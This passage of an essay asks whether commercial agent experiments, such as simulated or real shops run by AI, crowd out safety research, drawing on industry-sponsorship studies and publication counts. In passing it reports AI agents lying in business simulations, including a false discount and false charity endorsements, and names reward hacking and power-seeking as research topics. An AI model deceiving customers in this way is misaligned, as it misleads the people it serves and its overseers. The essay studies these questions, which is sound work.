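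*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes one of the clearer examples, a study by Fabbri and colleagues of projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40 percent of the projects looked at lack of exercise as a cause of poor health, and 10 percent at highly processed food. Both are reasonable topics, but research on exercise draws attention to customers' habits rather than the companies' products.

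A similar bias at an AI company would favor research on how people misuse agents over research on how agents mislead people. Anthropic's first review of its office shop fits this pattern, since the one clear safety item was that the agent resisted misuse by customers. Andon Labs' reports don't fit it, because they describe lies by agents running on several companies' models. Andon Labs' sales depend much less on those models' reputations than the companies' own sales do.

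The health research is less settled than these examples suggest. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some studies found that commercial ties skewed university agendas and others found that they didn't. It also criticizes the methods on both sides. Surveys can miss outside influence because researchers may not notice it in their own choices. Studies of direct links, such as sponsorship, overlook researchers who follow an industry's interests without taking its money. The second problem applies to business simulations, because a team can adopt Andon Labs' format without a financial tie to the company.

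### What AI companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six US universities. The researchers used language models to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. They divided credit for each paper according to its authors' employers, so a company with two of four authors received half the credit.

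Companies devoted a slightly larger share of their generative AI papers to safety than universities did, 16 percent compared with 12 percent. One might expect the opposite if commercial incentives drew companies away from safety. Companies' safety work also increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release. The alignment category explicitly includes deception, power-seeking and reward hacking, which are among the topics that commercial tasks supposedly displace.

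Many of the topics the companies neglected were commercial. Of their 1,527 papers, adjusted for authorship, nine mentioned finance and five mentioned advertising, marketing or hiring. Strauss and colleagues criticize companies for studying models in the laboratory and ignoring what happens once people use them. By that standard, running a real shop and publishing its logs helps fill the gap.

This evidence against the charge is weaker than it looks, because the category of alignment also includes making models functional and helpful, which improves the product as well as its safety. Ren and colleagues mention the objection that "alignment" often amounts to business alignment, or meeting people's preferences on tasks such as summarizing and completing code. They distrust untested arguments of this kind, but the high figure for MT-Bench is consistent with this one. Strauss and colleagues also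 found that research on agent safety was "notably absent", so the growth in alignment work doesn't show that companies were studying deception by agents over long periods.

The data are also old for this purpose, ending a month after the first Vending-Bench paper and before Anthropic described its office shop. They leave out system cards, the reports that accompany new models and often contain safety tests. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities both to commercial incentives and to a philosophy concerned with existential risk, but their counts can't show how much each contributed. Companies may also have avoided research on deployed products for fear of lawsuits.

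### Three claims about displacement

The case against commercial tasks consists of three claims: that the tasks are common, that they draw effort away from safety research, and that they change what people notice when they read the same logs.

Programming tasks dominate agent benchmarks, and commercial tasks are uncommon in them. Commercial tasks may be common in long-running experiments, but nobody seems to have counted those in a comparable way. A fair count would include every experiment in which an agent works for at least, say, a simulated month, and would weight each by running time or press coverage, because a single café experiment can attract more attention than a thousand coding problems.

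There is only indirect support for the claim that commercial tasks draw effort away from safety. Popular benchmarks do concentrate research, and sponsors probably influence topics in health, but neither finding shows that safety research on agents lost people or money to simulated shops. A direct test would follow the same researchers over time. Suppose that 100 researchers published 40 safety papers in the year before they took up business simulations and 30 in the year after, while 100 similar researchers who didn't take them up went from 40 to 36. The estimated loss would be:

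$$(40 - 30) - (40 - 36) = 6 \text{ papers}$$

Even this could mislead if the first group had already been losing interest in safety. A funder could provide better evidence by choosing at random among equally good proposals for business simulations and tracking what all the applicants did next.

None of this research directly tests whether a commercial framing changes what people notice. The correlations show that someone who sees only a profit or capability score will learn little about a model's honesty, but not that someone who reads the full logs would overlook a lie because the agent was running a shop. AI Digest treated a false discount differently from false charity endorsements, which suggests that a commercial framing can have this effect, but that is a single case.

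This claim is also the easiest to test. Researchers could take published logs from a business simulation, have an independent team list the false statements in them, and give the logs to two randomly chosen groups of readers. One group would see the final balance and explain how the business performed. The other would not see the balance and would describe whatever seemed important, with instructions that did not mention honesty. About 100 readers per group would be enough to distinguish a 40 percent chance of reporting a particular lie from a 60 percent chance. A third group could read the same logs with the shop presented as a charity, which would help separate the effect of a commercial setting from that of a profit score.
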